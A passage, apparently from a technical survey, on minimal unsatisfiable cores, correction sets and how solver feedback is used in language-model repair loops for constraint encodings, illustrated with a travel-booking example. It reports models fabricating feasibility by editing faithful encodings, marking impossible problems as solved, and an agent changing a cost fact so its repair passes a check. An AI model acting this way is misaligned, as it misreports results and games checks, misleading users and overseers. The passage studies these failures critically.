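Simplifying the formula before the search can also enlarge a core. Z3 may use an equation to eliminate a variable everywhere, and the rewritten constraints then depend on that equation even if the contradiction doesn't need it. In *getting a good unsat core with z3 logic qf bv*, de Moura looks at a user's script for which Z3 returned a core of three constraints with this step on and two with it off.

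*Minimal unsatisfiable core extraction for SMT*, by Guthmann, Strichman and Trostanetski, compares minimal cores with the ones Z3 returned by default on 498 benchmark problems. The minimal cores had 45% fewer clauses on average, but finding one took close to 30 seconds on average, compared with about 2.5 seconds for Z3's first core. These measurements date from 2016, and Z3 now has optional settings for shrinking cores, such as `sat.core.minimize`, which is listed in Mintlify's guide to the solver.

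### Deletion filtering

The simplest way to get a minimal core is to try removing each constraint in turn:

```
core = all tracked constraints
for each constraint c, in some order:
    if core without c is still unsatisfiable:
        remove c from core
return core
```

If the rest is still unsatisfiable, c is unnecessary and the loop drops it. If the rest becomes satisfiable, the conflict needs c, and the loop keeps it. The loop never has to come back to a constraint that it has kept. Later steps only remove constraints, and a satisfiable set stays satisfiable when it loses some of its members. The method therefore needs one solver call per constraint. For the trip, testing in the order C1 to C5 goes as follows:

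| Try removing | Constraints left | Solver's answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | C2, C3, C4, C5 | unsatisfiable | drop C1 |
| C2 | C3, C4, C5 | satisfiable | keep C2 |
| C3 | C2, C4, C5 | unsatisfiable | drop C3 |
| C4 | C2, C5 | unsatisfiable | drop C4 |
| C5 | C2 | satisfiable | keep C5 |

The result is {C2, C5}. The reverse order also takes five calls but ends with a different core:

| Try removing | Constraints left | Solver's answer | Decision |
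|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | C1, C2, C3, C4 | unsatisfiable | drop C5 |
| C4 | C1, C2, C3 | unsatisfiable | drop C4 |
| C3 | C1, C2 | satisfiable | keep C3 |
| C2 | C1, C3 | satisfiable | keep C2 |
| C1 | C2, C3 | satisfiable | keep C1 |

With the first order, the traveller learns only that the non-stop flight arrives too late, and with the second, only that the budget is too small for a non-stop flight and four stars. Both cores are correct and minimal, so the order of the lines in a program can determine which problem the user hears about, even if that order is arbitrary. Liffiton and Sakallah compare reporting a single core to pointing at one hole to explain why a sieve doesn't hold water.

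One shortcut reduces the number of calls. Each time the solver returns "unsatisfiable", it also returns a core, and the loop can drop every constraint outside that core. In the first table, removing C1 might return the core {C2, C5}. The loop would then drop C3 and C4 without testing them and need only three calls in all.

The other shortcut reuses the plans the solver finds. When the second table's loop removes C3, the solver can return a trip with the non-stop flight and the three-star hotel. Of C1, C2 and C3, this trip breaks only C3, so the core needs C3. Changing to the four-star hotel gives a trip that breaks only C1, so the core also needs C1. Changing to the one-stop flight then gives a trip that breaks only C2. One solver call is therefore enough to show that all three constraints are necessary. Guthmann and colleagues found that this technique cut the number of rounds by 34% on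 average when they minimised cores clause by clause. It improved the running time by only about 10%, partly because the solver has to check the arithmetic of each altered plan. The effect was negligible when they removed whole assertions, which is closer to what a traveller's wishes would require.

CPMpy, the Python library from the previous section, has a ready-made version of the loop. CPMpy's *Solving with assumptions* runs it with a single call, `mus(m.constraints)`.

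### QuickXplain

If the order decides what the user hears, the user's priorities ought to decide the order. Junker (2004), in *QUICKXPLAIN*, argues that users of interactive applications want explanations that contain their most important constraints. The QuickXplain method takes a ranked list and returns a minimal core that avoids the lowest-ranked constraint if possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Deletion filtering gives the same core if it tests the lowest-ranked constraints first. QuickXplain can get there with fewer calls because it is able to discard many constraints at once:

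```
QX(on, new, C):             # C is ranked, most important first
    if new is not empty and "on" is unsatisfiable:
        return nothing
    if C has one member:
        return C
    split C into A (the more important half) and B (the rest)
    from_B = QX(on + A, A, B)
    from_A = QX(on + from_B, from_B, A)
    return from_A + from_B
```

Here `on` contains the constraints that are switched on, and `new` contains those that the previous step added. If `new` is empty, nothing has changed, so the method skips the solver call. After a first check shows that the whole request is unsatisfiable, the search starts with `QX(nothing, nothing, all constraints)`.

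Suppose the traveller ranks C1 highest and C5 lowest, and the first split puts C1, C2 and C3 in the upper half. The method switches on that half and checks which constraints in the lower half are still needed for a conflict. The upper half is already unsatisfiable, so one solver call eliminates both C4 and C5 from the core. Four more calls show that C1, C2 and C3 all belong to the core. If the traveller ranks C5 highest and C1 lowest, the method returns {C2, C5}, also in five calls.

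QuickXplain therefore saves no calls on five constraints. For n constraints and a core of k, it needs at most about 2k × log₂(n/k) + 2k calls, compared with n for plain deletion. With 1,000 constraints and a core of three, that is at most 56 calls instead of 1,000. But if the core contains 500 of the 1,000 constraints, the limit rises to 2,000, and plain deletion is the safer choice. So QuickXplain works best on long lists of constraints with small conflicts, such as those in product configuration, where Junker reports that an industrial tool already used it. For a travel request with a dozen wishes, the ranking probably matters more than the number of calls saved.

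### From conflicts to corrections

To make the request possible, the traveller has to break every conflict at once. A *minimal correction set* (MCS) is a set of constraints whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, with none removed needlessly. The trip has three:

| Constraints given up | Trip that becomes possible |
|---|---|
| C2 | One-stop, four-star, $760, arriving at 11:00 |
| C1 and C5 | Non-stop, four-star, $970, arriving at 14:00 |
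| C3 and C5 | Non-stop, three-star, $790, arriving at 14:00 |

The remaining combination, the one-stop flight with the three-star hotel, breaks C2 and C3. These two don't form a minimal correction set, because giving up C2 alone is enough.

Minimal cores and minimal correction sets determine each other. As long as all the members of a core remain, the request is impossible, so a correction set must contain at least one constraint from every minimal core. A set with this property is a *hitting set*. The minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal cores, and the minimal cores are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal correction sets. Raymond Reiter used hitting sets in 1987 to diagnose faulty systems, where each conflict is a group of parts that cannot all be working properly. Liffiton and Sakallah show that one list can be turned into the other by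 multiplying out, as in school algebra. For the trip, the two minimal cores give

(C1 or C2 or C3) and (C2 or C5) = C2 or (C1 and C5) or (C3 and C5)

and the three correction sets give

C2 and (C1 or C5) and (C3 or C5) = (C2 and C5) or (C1 and C2 and C3).

Each bracket on the left lists the members of one set, and the formula requires at least one member from each set. The alternatives on the right are the minimal ways to meet that requirement. C4, the museum constraint, appears on neither side, so dropping it can never help.

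A later section on impossible requests discusses which correction the traveller should accept. Some methods assign a penalty for discarding each constraint and look for the correction set with the lowest total penalty. Russo and colleagues do this with statistical test results, setting a higher penalty for discarding a strong result than a weak one. A user who disagrees can raise the penalty for discarding a result or insist on keeping it, and then the solver runs again.

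### Finding every core

A complete list of minimal cores can be very long. Suppose a traveller wants to visit 20 sights but has time for only nine, and each visit is a separate constraint. Any ten visits conflict, but any nine fit, so each of the 184,756 possible groups of ten is a minimal core. This is the most minimal cores that 20 constraints can have, because no minimal core can contain another. The traveller would learn more from one sentence saying that there is time for nine sights.

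Liffiton and Sakallah's method, CAMUS, finds the correction sets first, because showing that a set of constraints is satisfiable is usually easier than proving that it isn't. It lets the solver switch off one constraint, then two, and so on. After finding a correction set, it adds a clause requiring at least one member of that set to stay on, so the solver doesn't return the same set again. For the trip, it finds {C2} when one constraint may be off, and {C1, C5} and {C3, C5} when two may be off. With the added clauses, the solver finds no more correction sets, and a separate procedure computes the cores as hitting sets of these three.

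The weakness of CAMUS is that it cannot return any core until it has found all the correction sets, which may be too numerous. MARCO, a later method, returns both as it goes. It keeps a record of which subsets it has already settled and repeatedly picks a largest subset that is still open. If the subset is unsatisfiable, MARCO shrinks it to a minimal core, for instance by deletion, and then rules out every larger set that contains that core. If the subset is satisfiable, MARCO adds constraints until no more fit. The constraints left out form a minimal correction set, and everything inside the enlarged subset is settled. On the trip, it could proceed like this:

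| Subset tried | Solver's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All five | unsatisfiable | Core {C2, C5} |
| C1, C2, C3, C4 | unsatisfiable | Core {C1, C2, C3} |
| C1, C3, C4, C5 | satisfiable | Correction set {C2} |
| C2, C3, C4 | satisfiable | Correction set {C1, C5} |
| C1, C2, C4 | satisfiable | Correction set {C3, C5} |

These five rounds determine whether each of the 32 subsets is satisfiable. On a larger problem, a user could stop MARCO after a minute and keep the cores found by then.

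Recent work tries to find more cores with the same effort. In *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes*, Kabir and Meel (2025) express the search as an answer set program whose smallest solutions are minimal cores, then solve it with clingo. With an hour per problem, their method found more cores than MARCO on 555 problems and fewer on 86. Most of its failures were on large formulas, so they also built a hybrid that uses an existing method for formulas with 5,000 or more clauses.

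Ijima and Yawata (2026), in *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration*, trained a neural network to predict which constraints to remove. The solver checks each prediction and corrects it if necessary, so a poor prediction wastes solver calls but doesn't produce a false core. Within 10,000 calls, the MARCO method found about 1.8 times as many minimal cores and maximal satisfiable sets with the network as without it on small random SAT problems, and 1.3 times as many on SMT problems. With the same number of calls, two other methods benefited less or did worse: TOME found 1.11 times as many with the network, and ReMUS found 0.75 times as many.

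Neither paper tests encodings of everyday requests. For a request with a few dozen constraints, choosing which cores to show is probably harder than finding them fast enough.

### Minimal and smallest

A *minimal* core has no unnecessary members, but another core may be smaller. {C1, C2, C3} is minimal, although the core {C2, C5} is smaller. Finding a smallest core can take much more computation than finding a minimal one. Deletion filtering finds a minimal core with one solver call per constraint, but proving that a core is the smallest requires ruling out every smaller one. Guthmann and colleagues note that, for Boolean clauses, the smallest-core problem belongs to the class Σ₂, which researchers believe to be harder than SAT. *A Branch and Bound Algorithm for Extracting Smallest Minimal Unsatisfiable Subformulas* (Liffiton, Mneimneh and colleagues, 2008) presents a dedicated search for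 smallest cores.

The smallest core is easy to read, but another core may be more useful. A traveller who cares a lot about money and little about arriving by noon should probably see {C1, C2, C3} first, and QuickXplain can return that core first without having to find the smallest one.

### What should get a label?

A core can only be as specific as its labels. Suppose the stay lasts four days, and the traveller wants to visit five museums but no more than one a day. If the daily limit has a single label, the core contains two items, the five-museum requirement and the limit, which makes the problem easy to see. If each day's limit has its own label, the core contains five items, the requirement and four separate limits, and shows the same conflict less clearly.

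Suppose the traveller has asked for two particular museums on Tuesday, but a rule allows only one museum a day. If the rule has a single label for all days, the core contains the two visits and the general limit. If each day's limit has its own label, the core contains the two visits and Tuesday's limit, so a program could lift the limit for that day and keep it for the others. One compromise is to label each instance with the rule's name and the day, such as `one_museum_tuesday`, and to group the labels by rule when showing the core to a person.

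Minimising should then happen at the level the person will see. In *Finding Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of Declarative Specifications*, Torlak, Chang and Jackson worked with Alloy, a language for describing software designs. Alloy's tool translates each design into Boolean clauses, and a small core of clauses can come from many lines of the design. The tool's earlier method typically highlighted two to three times as many constraints as a minimal core contains. Their new method first maps the clauses back to lines of the design, then tests removing those lines.

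Unlabelled background facts never appear in a core, even when the conflict depends on them. Smith, in *cvc4 how to get proper unsat core*, asked why the solver CVC4 returned six formulas instead of the expected three selectors. The reply was that the three selectors don't conflict by themselves, since they can all be true at once. The conflict also depends on the formulas that give them their meaning.

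The core can be empty. If the encoding states as background facts both that the flight arrives at 14:00 and that it arrives at 11:00, no plan can exist, whatever the traveller wants. Z3 then reports "unsatisfiable" with an empty core. A repair loop should treat this as a sign that the facts are wrong, because dropping the traveller's wishes cannot fix the conflict.

A programmer who suspects that a fact is wrong can label the facts too and run the solver again. If each fare, each hotel rate and the rule for adding up the cost has its own label, the core for the budget conflict has six members: C1, C2, C3, the cost rule, the $520 fare and the $150 rate. That list is too detailed for most travellers, but it would lead the programmer to the mistyped fare from the first section, because there would be only two prices to check.

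Torlak and colleagues found one of their own mistakes this way. One of them had described logical proofs in Alloy and checked that no set of clauses could have both a solution and a proof that it has none. The check passed, but the core didn't include the definition of a solution, which the claim should depend on. The check had passed only because one rule in the description was so strict that no proof could exist.

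## Can a core help a model correct its own faulty formula?

The Alloy researchers could use a core to find their mistake because they knew what they had meant to write. A language model in a repair loop has only the traveller's request to compare the core with, and it must also decide whether there is a mistake at all. An invented four-star rule and a real one give the same core, but they call for different responses:

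| | The model edits until a plan appears | The model leaves the encoding alone |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty encoding, a trip exists | It may find the trip | It wrongly reports that no trip exists |
| Faithful encoding, no trip exists | Fabricated feasibility | It correctly reports that no trip exists |

A fair test of a repair method needs both solvable and impossible problems, because a loop that always edits the formula will invent trips for impossible requests, while one that never edits it will reject requests it could have met.

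### Repair from error messages

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used an early repair loop that did not involve cores. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 translated a reasoning problem into a formal language, and a solver tried to run the result. If the solver returned an error message, the model received the message, its faulty formula and examples of common errors with their fixes, then tried again. The loop stopped when the formula ran or the model reached the limit on attempts.

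More formulas ran as a result, but GPT-4's working formulas were no more likely to be right. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, the share of GPT-4's formulas that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, while accuracy among them fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. On puzzles from the US law school admission test, the share that ran rose from 32.6% to 39.8%, while accuracy fell from 60.0% to 58.8%. With GPT-3.5, accuracy rose by about 2.5 percentage points on each set. Pan and colleagues explain that error messages help make an invalid formula valid, but a valid formula can still misstate the problem. In *LOGIC-LM++* (2024), a follow-up, the model also sees more of the problem statement during repair.

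Newer models make fewer mistakes that stop a formula from running, so there are fewer mistakes to fix using error messages. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, two Claude models got 1,088 first attempts at logic problems wrong, and 957 of those ran without an error. Repair from error messages alone did not improve results on the logic problems, but it added 10.7 percentage points on constraint problems in MiniZinc, where crashes were still the most common failure. A formula that the solver reports as unsatisfiable has also run without an error, so a loop like Logic-LM's accepts that result as the answer.

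### A loop that returns cores

In *From Errors to Proofs*, Dipankar Sarkar has the loop treat "unsatisfiable" as a possible mistake and gives the model a minimal core. The system uses answer set programming, a close relative of SAT in which some rules generate candidate solutions and others eliminate them. Every decision takes the form `assign(Variable, Value)`. For example, a program to colour four points, all connected to each other, with three colours could look like this:

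```
node(n1;n2;n3;n4).      colour(c1;c2;c3).
border(n1,n2).  border(n1,n3).  border(n1,n4).
border(n2,n3).  border(n2,n4).  border(n3,n4).

1 { assign(N,C) : colour(C) } 1 :- node(N).
:- assign(X,C), assign(Y,C), border(X,Y).
```

The first three lines are facts. The next line, called a choice rule, gives each point exactly one colour. The last line is a constraint that forbids two connected points from having the same colour. Because rosters, seating plans and colourings all use `assign`, one program can check the answers to all of them. In this format, a core can contain the constraints but not the facts or the choice rule.

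After each run of the solver, clingo, the system distinguishes four outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| OK | The solver found a solution | Nothing, and the loop ends |
| Syntax error | The program contains a malformed rule | The error message and a request to fix the rule |
| Empty | The solver's answer contains no `assign` | A request to add the choice rule |
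| Unsatisfiable | No solution exists | A minimal core |

The system finds the core by deletion filtering, without using the correct answer. It then quotes the core's constraints in a prompt to the model. The model should correct or remove a constraint that misstates the problem, but leave the encoding unchanged if the problem really is impossible. The loop allows up to three rounds of repair.

In one of Sarkar's examples, the model had to schedule six workers over five days, and its first encoding was unsatisfiable. The core contained seven constraints: the number of workers needed on the last day and a work limit for each of the six workers. The model found that it had made the last day's requirement stricter than the one in the text, relaxed it, and got a valid roster on the next run. The core narrowed the search to seven constraints, but six were correct, so the model still had to read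 the text to find the fault.

The colouring problem above differs because four points that are all connected to one another need four colours. Sarkar ran it with the model DeepSeek-V3.2, once with the core prompt and once with a plain prompt containing only clingo's message that it had found no answer set. With the plain prompt, the model weakened the colouring rule, and clingo then returned an invalid solution in which the connected points n3 and n4 had the same colour. With the core prompt, the model judged the rule correct and left it unchanged in every round, and the system reported that the problem was impossible.

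### What the cores improved

Sarkar tested the method on 77 problems from seven domains, including colouring, seating, timetabling and duty scheduling. Fourteen of the problems were impossible. The main model was Gemma 4 31B, which gave these results:

| Method with Gemma 4 31B | Correct, all 77 problems | Fabricated solutions, 14 impossible problems |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 74.0% | 3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning in words | 98.7% | 0 |
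| Encoding without repair | 84.4% | 0 |
| Encoding with plain repair | 88.3% | 0 |
| Encoding with core repair | 89.6% | 0 |

Core repair solved one more of the 77 problems than plain repair, a difference well within noise. Without repair, Gemma's encodings were right on every problem in six of the domains and on none in duty scheduling. Scheduling requires counting, because each day needs enough workers and no worker may have too many shifts. The percentages imply that there were 12 scheduling problems. Core repair solved four of them, raising the score from 0% to 33%, and plain repair evidently solved three. A list of clashing constraints is of limited use to a model that can't express the requirement correctly, and Sarkar suggests that a worked example of counting might have helped more.

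Gemma did best without a solver. Reasoning step by step, it solved 76 of the 77 problems and failed only on a colouring problem with 90 points, which the core loop solved. Sarkar therefore bases the case for the solver on its ability to prove an answer optimal or a problem impossible, rather than on accuracy.

The large effect appeared with DeepSeek-V3.2, which Sarkar describes as the weaker model. It fabricated solutions to 11 of the 14 impossible problems with plain repair, but to only 1 with core repair. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Clingo's answers in these cases did satisfy the programs it received, but the model had edited those programs until they no longer described the problem. Sarkar's claim that no version of the pipeline ever fabricates a solution is true only of Gemma.

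When DeepSeek answered the same 14 problems directly, it fabricated nothing, so the plain repair loop caused the fabrications that the core then mostly removed. A model that is told up to three times that its program has no answer will probably change something. The published results for DeepSeek cover only the impossible problems, on which a loop that never edited anything would also do well. It is therefore unclear whether the core helped DeepSeek correct faulty encodings of solvable problems or only made it edit less.

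### Was it the core or the permission?

The prompt with the core also includes an instruction, missing from the plain prompt, to leave the encoding unchanged if the problem is impossible. Sarkar attributes any difference between the loops to the core, but this instruction could account for much of it.

The colouring example suggests this. If the program has only one constraint, as in the version above, any core must consist of that constraint, and the model could have worked this out from the word "unsatisfiable" alone. The core prompt added only a quotation of a rule the model had written itself and permission to leave that rule unchanged.

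Prompt wording alone can change how often models reject impossible problems. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems, some with a load or speed beyond what the structure could withstand. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted some impossible designs when asked for a full set of results. When asked only whether the design was feasible, they rejected every impossible design in a new set, including those they had accepted when asked for full results, and rejected no feasible ones. Rewording the instruction on when to decline also increased rejections on the original beam problems, though not consistently on new designs.

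Letting a model leave an encoding unchanged could also lead it to give up on a faulty encoding that it could have fixed. Yang and Wang (2026) found a similar tradeoff in a related experiment, described in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*. They replaced the reply option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Three of the four models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer valid ones.

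Stronger models also fabricated feasibility in the same experiment. Under the original prompt, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a corrected version but still marked the original as solved, so software that reads only the status would miss the warning.

To separate the core from the permission, an experiment would need four prompts that are otherwise identical:

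| | Without permission | With permission to leave the encoding unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsatisfiable" only | Sarkar's plain prompt | Not tested |
| "Unsatisfiable" and the core | Not tested | Sarkar's core prompt |

The core would account for most of the drop in fabrication if showing it without permission also cut the rate to about 1 in 14, but for little of the drop if "unsatisfiable" with permission did so. A fifth prompt could list the same number of constraints as the core, chosen at random, to test whether it matters which ones the model sees. The experiment should also include faulty encodings of solvable problems, because otherwise the best strategy would be to change nothing.

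Related work already uses similar controls. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* compares several levels of feedback with the rest of the prompt held fixed, and *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) includes a "random" condition alongside diagnosed repair. In one of its tests, with Claude and 150 traffic rules, 44.7% of the rules passed an equivalence check without repair. The pass rate was 66.7% in the random condition and 85.3% with diagnosed repair, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on the diagnosis.

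### When the core contains only innocent constraints

Even with a better prompt, a core can consist of correct constraints while the error is elsewhere. Suppose the traveller no longer needs a non-stop flight but still wants the $900 limit (C1), the four stars (C3), the museum and arrival by noon. The one-stop flight with the four-star hotel meets all four wishes for $760. But the model's cost equation includes four hotel nights instead of three, so the same trip appears to cost $310 + $600 = $910. The non-stop flight would cost even more, so the solver returns the core {C1, C3}.

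C1 and C3 both match the request exactly. Sarkar's prompt would leave the model with two options, both wrong. It could change one of the constraints, but dropping the four-star requirement would give the traveller a worse hotel for no reason, and raising the budget to $910 would produce the right trip with an incorrect price. Or it could leave the encoding unchanged and report that a possible trip is impossible. A model that reads carefully is more likely to make this second mistake, because it will compare C1 and C3 with the request and find nothing wrong with either.

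If the background facts had labels too, the core would also contain the cost equation, both fares and the $150 hotel rate. The prompt would then need a third option, that a fact or definition is wrong. Sarkar's system has no such option for unsatisfiable programs, although the model writes both the facts and the constraints.

Pointing a model to a correct constraint can still help it find the error. The repair system in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* removes blocks of constraints from an unsatisfiable MiniZinc program to find one whose removal makes the rest satisfiable. In the river puzzle from the first section, that block was the correct rule that the boat alternates between the two shores. Seeing it still led the model to the miscounted crossings, presumably because the number of crossings determines where an alternating boat ends up.

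The system's feedback also includes data that the conflicting block refers to. In a bus-scheduling problem, the model's program required shifts to cover work items 1 to 24, but the items in the data were numbered 0 to 23. When the model reviewed its own program, it attributed the conflict to item 0 in the data, and its repair failed. The system's feedback identified the coverage rule and included the range 0 to 23, and the model then corrected the rule.

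The same system keeps a rewrite only if its automatic checks find less wrong than before. When both used this filter, the system's diagnosis beat the model's own review by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Removing the filter lowered performance by 0.9 to 5.1 points, depending on the formal language. These figures cover many kinds of error, so they don't isolate the benefit of locating conflicts. For MiniZinc, the checks also count an "unsatisfiable" result as a fault in itself. That makes sense if every problem has a solution, but if a request is impossible, it could push the loop to misstate the request so that it appears solvable.

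A core also can't help when a faulty encoding is satisfiable. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), unsatisfiable programs made up 67.0% of the errors that remained after revision when the model had no reference guide to the language, but only 40.3% when it had one.

### Does the repaired model make sense?

In *OptiRepair*, Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) tested repair on linear programs, which minimise or maximise a quantity under linear constraints. For linear programs, the equivalent of a minimal core is an *irreducible infeasible subsystem* (IIS), which can include limits on single variables as well as constraints.

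Ao and colleagues generated 976 supply-chain models, in which orders pass from a retailer through intermediate stages to a factory, and planted one error in each. Most of these errors made the model infeasible. Every original model had a solution, so the experiment tests whether the agent can correct a faulty formula, but not whether it can leave a correct formula unchanged when the problem is impossible.

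The agent had up to 20 steps to request the IIS, change or remove constraints and run the solver again. Once the solver found a solution, a program checked whether it made practical sense, using up to five checks depending on the type of error. For example, it checked that order sizes did not vary wildly and that the costs in the model matched the description. If a check failed, the agent received an explanation and had up to three more rounds.

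On 284 test problems, 22 general-purpose language models reached a solvable model 27.6% of the time on average, and 21.3% of the time the result also passed the checks. The best, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did both on 42.2% of problems. The 27.6% figure overstates how often they repaired a model, because 30 of the problems had a cost error that left the model solvable from the start, so an agent could apparently score more than 10% without repairing anything. Newer language models would probably do better.

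Two small models with 8 billion parameters, trained for the task, reached a solvable model in 97.2% of cases. Their results also passed the checks in 81.7% and 80.3% of cases. They had trained on the same ten types of error in different supply chains, so part of their advantage may come from recognising familiar errors. How far the IIS helped a general model depended on the error:

| Planted error | What the IIS contains | GPT-5.2 | Trained Qwen3-8B |
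|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible stock balance | The faulty constraint | 73.3% | 96.7% |
| Overstated demand | Several demand constraints and capacity limits | 7.4% | 85.2% |
| Wrong time period in the demand rule | Several demand constraints | 6.7% | 86.7% |

The percentages count only repairs that also passed the checks. GPT-5.2 did well when the IIS directly identified the fault, but it nearly always failed on the other two errors in the table, for which Ao and colleagues describe the IIS as misleading. It repaired 41.9% of wrong delivery times and 38.7% of understated capacities, although these errors also had to be traced through several stages. The trained Qwen model scored higher on all five errors, but its training also penalised changes to constraints outside the IIS, which could discourage the right repair for a mistake like the four-night cost equation.

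Ao and colleagues report that about one in four feasible repairs failed the practical checks. Three models that often replied in the wrong format raise this figure, and the average for the other 19 models is closer to one in eight.

Passing the checks doesn't guarantee a good repair either. In one published example, the retailer could order at most 20 units per period, while average demand was 45. The trained agent used the IIS to find this limit and raised it to 50, and the solver then found a solution. That solution failed a check because the retailer held more stock than the warehouse, although storage cost $8 a unit at the retailer and only $3 at the warehouse. The agent changed the retailer's cost to $3, and the result passed all five checks.

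Nothing in the example suggests that the real cost had changed. Under Ao and colleagues' rules, storage should be cheaper further from the customer, so $8 and $3 were plausible figures. The agent seems to have altered a fact to satisfy the check, even though one of the five checks should catch that. In the trip example, this would be like entering the $520 fare as $450 to make the four-star, non-stop trip fit the $900 budget.

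This would be harder for the agent if the check compared its repair with something the agent couldn't edit. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a written mathematical model with the code that should implement it. An SMT solver looks for a decision that one allows and the other forbids. If it finds one, the system uses it to guide a repair, and adopts the repaired version only if it passes the required checks again. On 3,034 problems, the share of outputs in which the mathematics and the code matched rose from 43.2% to 88.2%. The share that both matched and gave the correct answer rose only from 25.2% to 40.2%, because the mathematics and the code can match and still misrepresent the request.

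## What should give way when the request itself is impossible?

Sometimes the model compares the core with the request, as in *From Errors to Proofs*, and finds that every constraint is faithful. The traveller did ask for all five things, C1 to C5, and the prices are right, so at least one wish has to change. The solver can work out which changes would be enough, but it has no information about which the traveller would mind least.

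### A planner that asks the traveller

Hao and colleagues presented their travel planner at a conference in April 2025, but most of their experiments used older models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. Their main benchmark was TravelPlanner. Each request gives a starting point, dates, a budget and a trip length of three, five or seven days, with one to three cities to visit. A request may also restrict transport, cuisine, room type or house rules. The planner chooses from a database with 3.8 million flights, 9,552 restaurants and 5,064 places to stay.

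Before writing code, the model writes steps in English that cover nine subjects, such as destinations, departure dates and transport. For a five-day trip, one step puts the first journey on day 0 and the last on day 4. The prompt contains three example requests with human-written steps and code.

The 93.9% success rate on the 1,000 test requests, mentioned in the first section, came from Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 reached 90.2%, or 97.0% when it first summarised each request in a fixed format. Only 1.3% of requests hit the 30-minute limit, so most failures had another cause. Mistral Large, for example, treated "no shared room" as a type of room to look for, which caused about half of its missing plans in one test. An error like this can make a possible request look impossible. A loop that took every conflict to the traveller would then ask them to give up a wish that the hotels could meet.

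The TravelPlanner test requests all have solutions, so Hao and colleagues needed other requests to test repair. They wrote 39 impossible requests for trips between ten major cities in Christmas week 2023, and altered 12 TravelPlanner requests to make them impossible. The Christmas requests were impossible because the budget was too low or the data contained no suitable non-stop flight, airline or attraction, and 27 of the 39 had more than one of these problems.

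GPT-4 ran the repair loop described in the first section, using each core to suggest how the user could change the request. If the request was still impossible after a change, GPT-4 repeated the process with the new core.

No real travellers took part. Hao and colleagues simulated one user who accepted every suggestion and others who each refused to change one particular thing and explained why. A run succeeded if it produced a feasible plan within ten rounds. The Christmas requests gave these success rates:

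| Simulated user | Full loop | Without the core | Without the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every suggestion | 89.7% | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Won't change the budget | 59.0% | 61.5% | 20.5% |
| Won't change the non-stop rule | 84.6% | 69.2% | 28.2% |
| Won't change the airline | 64.1% | 53.8% | 20.5% |
| Won't change the attractions | 89.7% | 69.2% | 23.1% |
| Won't change the cities | 84.6% | 53.8% | 33.3% |
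| Average | 78.6% | 63.7% | 25.2% |

The core also reduced the number of rounds needed, since the full loop reached 63.7% after three rounds and the version without the core took ten to match that. On the 12 altered TravelPlanner requests, the full loop averaged 85.0%, compared with 80% without the core and 25.0% without the solver. The first two differ by only three runs out of 60.

When users refused to change the budget, the version without the core repaired one more request in each set than the version with it. Perhaps a core that contains the budget makes the model keep suggesting changes to the budget, though the experiment didn't test this. The version without the solver couldn't check its suggestions, so it had only one round, and its low scores partly reflect the lack of further attempts.

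When the five users with a fixed wish explained their refusals instead of answering only yes or no, the average on the Christmas requests rose from 70.8% to 76.4%.

A bigger weakness is that any feasible plan counted as a success, however much of the request the loop had changed. With the user who accepted everything, a loop that dropped the non-stop flight, the four-star requirement and the museum would have scored as well as one that dropped only the non-stop flight. The 78.6% is therefore the rate at which the loop found some feasible plan, and a traveller might have preferred a different one.

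### Needless concessions

Negotiating over one core at a time can lead the traveller to make a concession they didn't need to make. Suppose the solver first returns {C1, C2, C3}: the $900 limit, the non-stop flight and the four stars. The traveller wants to keep the flight and the hotel, so they raise the limit to $970. The solver runs again and returns {C2, C5}, because the non-stop flight lands at 14:00. Arriving by noon matters more to this traveller than avoiding a stop, so they give up C2. The solver then finds the one-stop flight with the four-star hotel for $760, so the traveller could have kept the original $900 limit.

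The higher limit could even do harm, because it is still in the encoding. If the airline also sold a one-stop morning flight for $480, the solver could return a $930 trip that includes that flight.

*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes a factory planner in which a second conflict appeared in the same way. A database records what each machine can do, and the planner converts a production request into an SMT problem. If the problem is unsatisfiable, GPT-4o analyses the core and proposes a change, which takes effect only after a person approves it.

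One request called for a part with a depth of 2 mm, but the drilling module handles only 5 to 10 mm. It also gave station 15 as the destination, while the conveyor runs from station 3 to station 7. The solver returned the second core only after the system had applied a repair for the first.

The same request also produced a bad repair. Station 7 would have kept the transport the user wanted, but in two of five repetitions the system proposed station 3, where the conveyor starts, as the new destination. The solver then found a plan that left out the transport, because the part no longer had to go anywhere.

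Vieira da Silva and colleagues ran 23 test cases on a laboratory production system. The system fully answered nine of ten questions about the machines, handled all four feasible requests, gave satisfactory explanations for three of four infeasible ones and found a plan in all five cases that needed repair. The repair result has the same weakness as the travel experiment, because a case counted as a success if the system applied the repair and then found a plan. Human approval doesn't fully solve the problem either, because someone who sees "change the destination to station 3" may approve it without realising that the transport step will disappear. The user should see the new plan before approving the change.

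In one of the five repair cases, a user reported that the conveyor was defective, and the system removed it from the database. It was right to change this background fact because the fact itself had changed. Lowering the drill's 5 mm minimum in the database would also make the 2 mm request satisfiable, but the real drill still couldn't do the job.

Needless concessions are avoidable if the program shows the traveller the minimal correction sets instead of the cores. Each one resolves every conflict at once, so the choice can't lead to another core. For the trip, the message could be:

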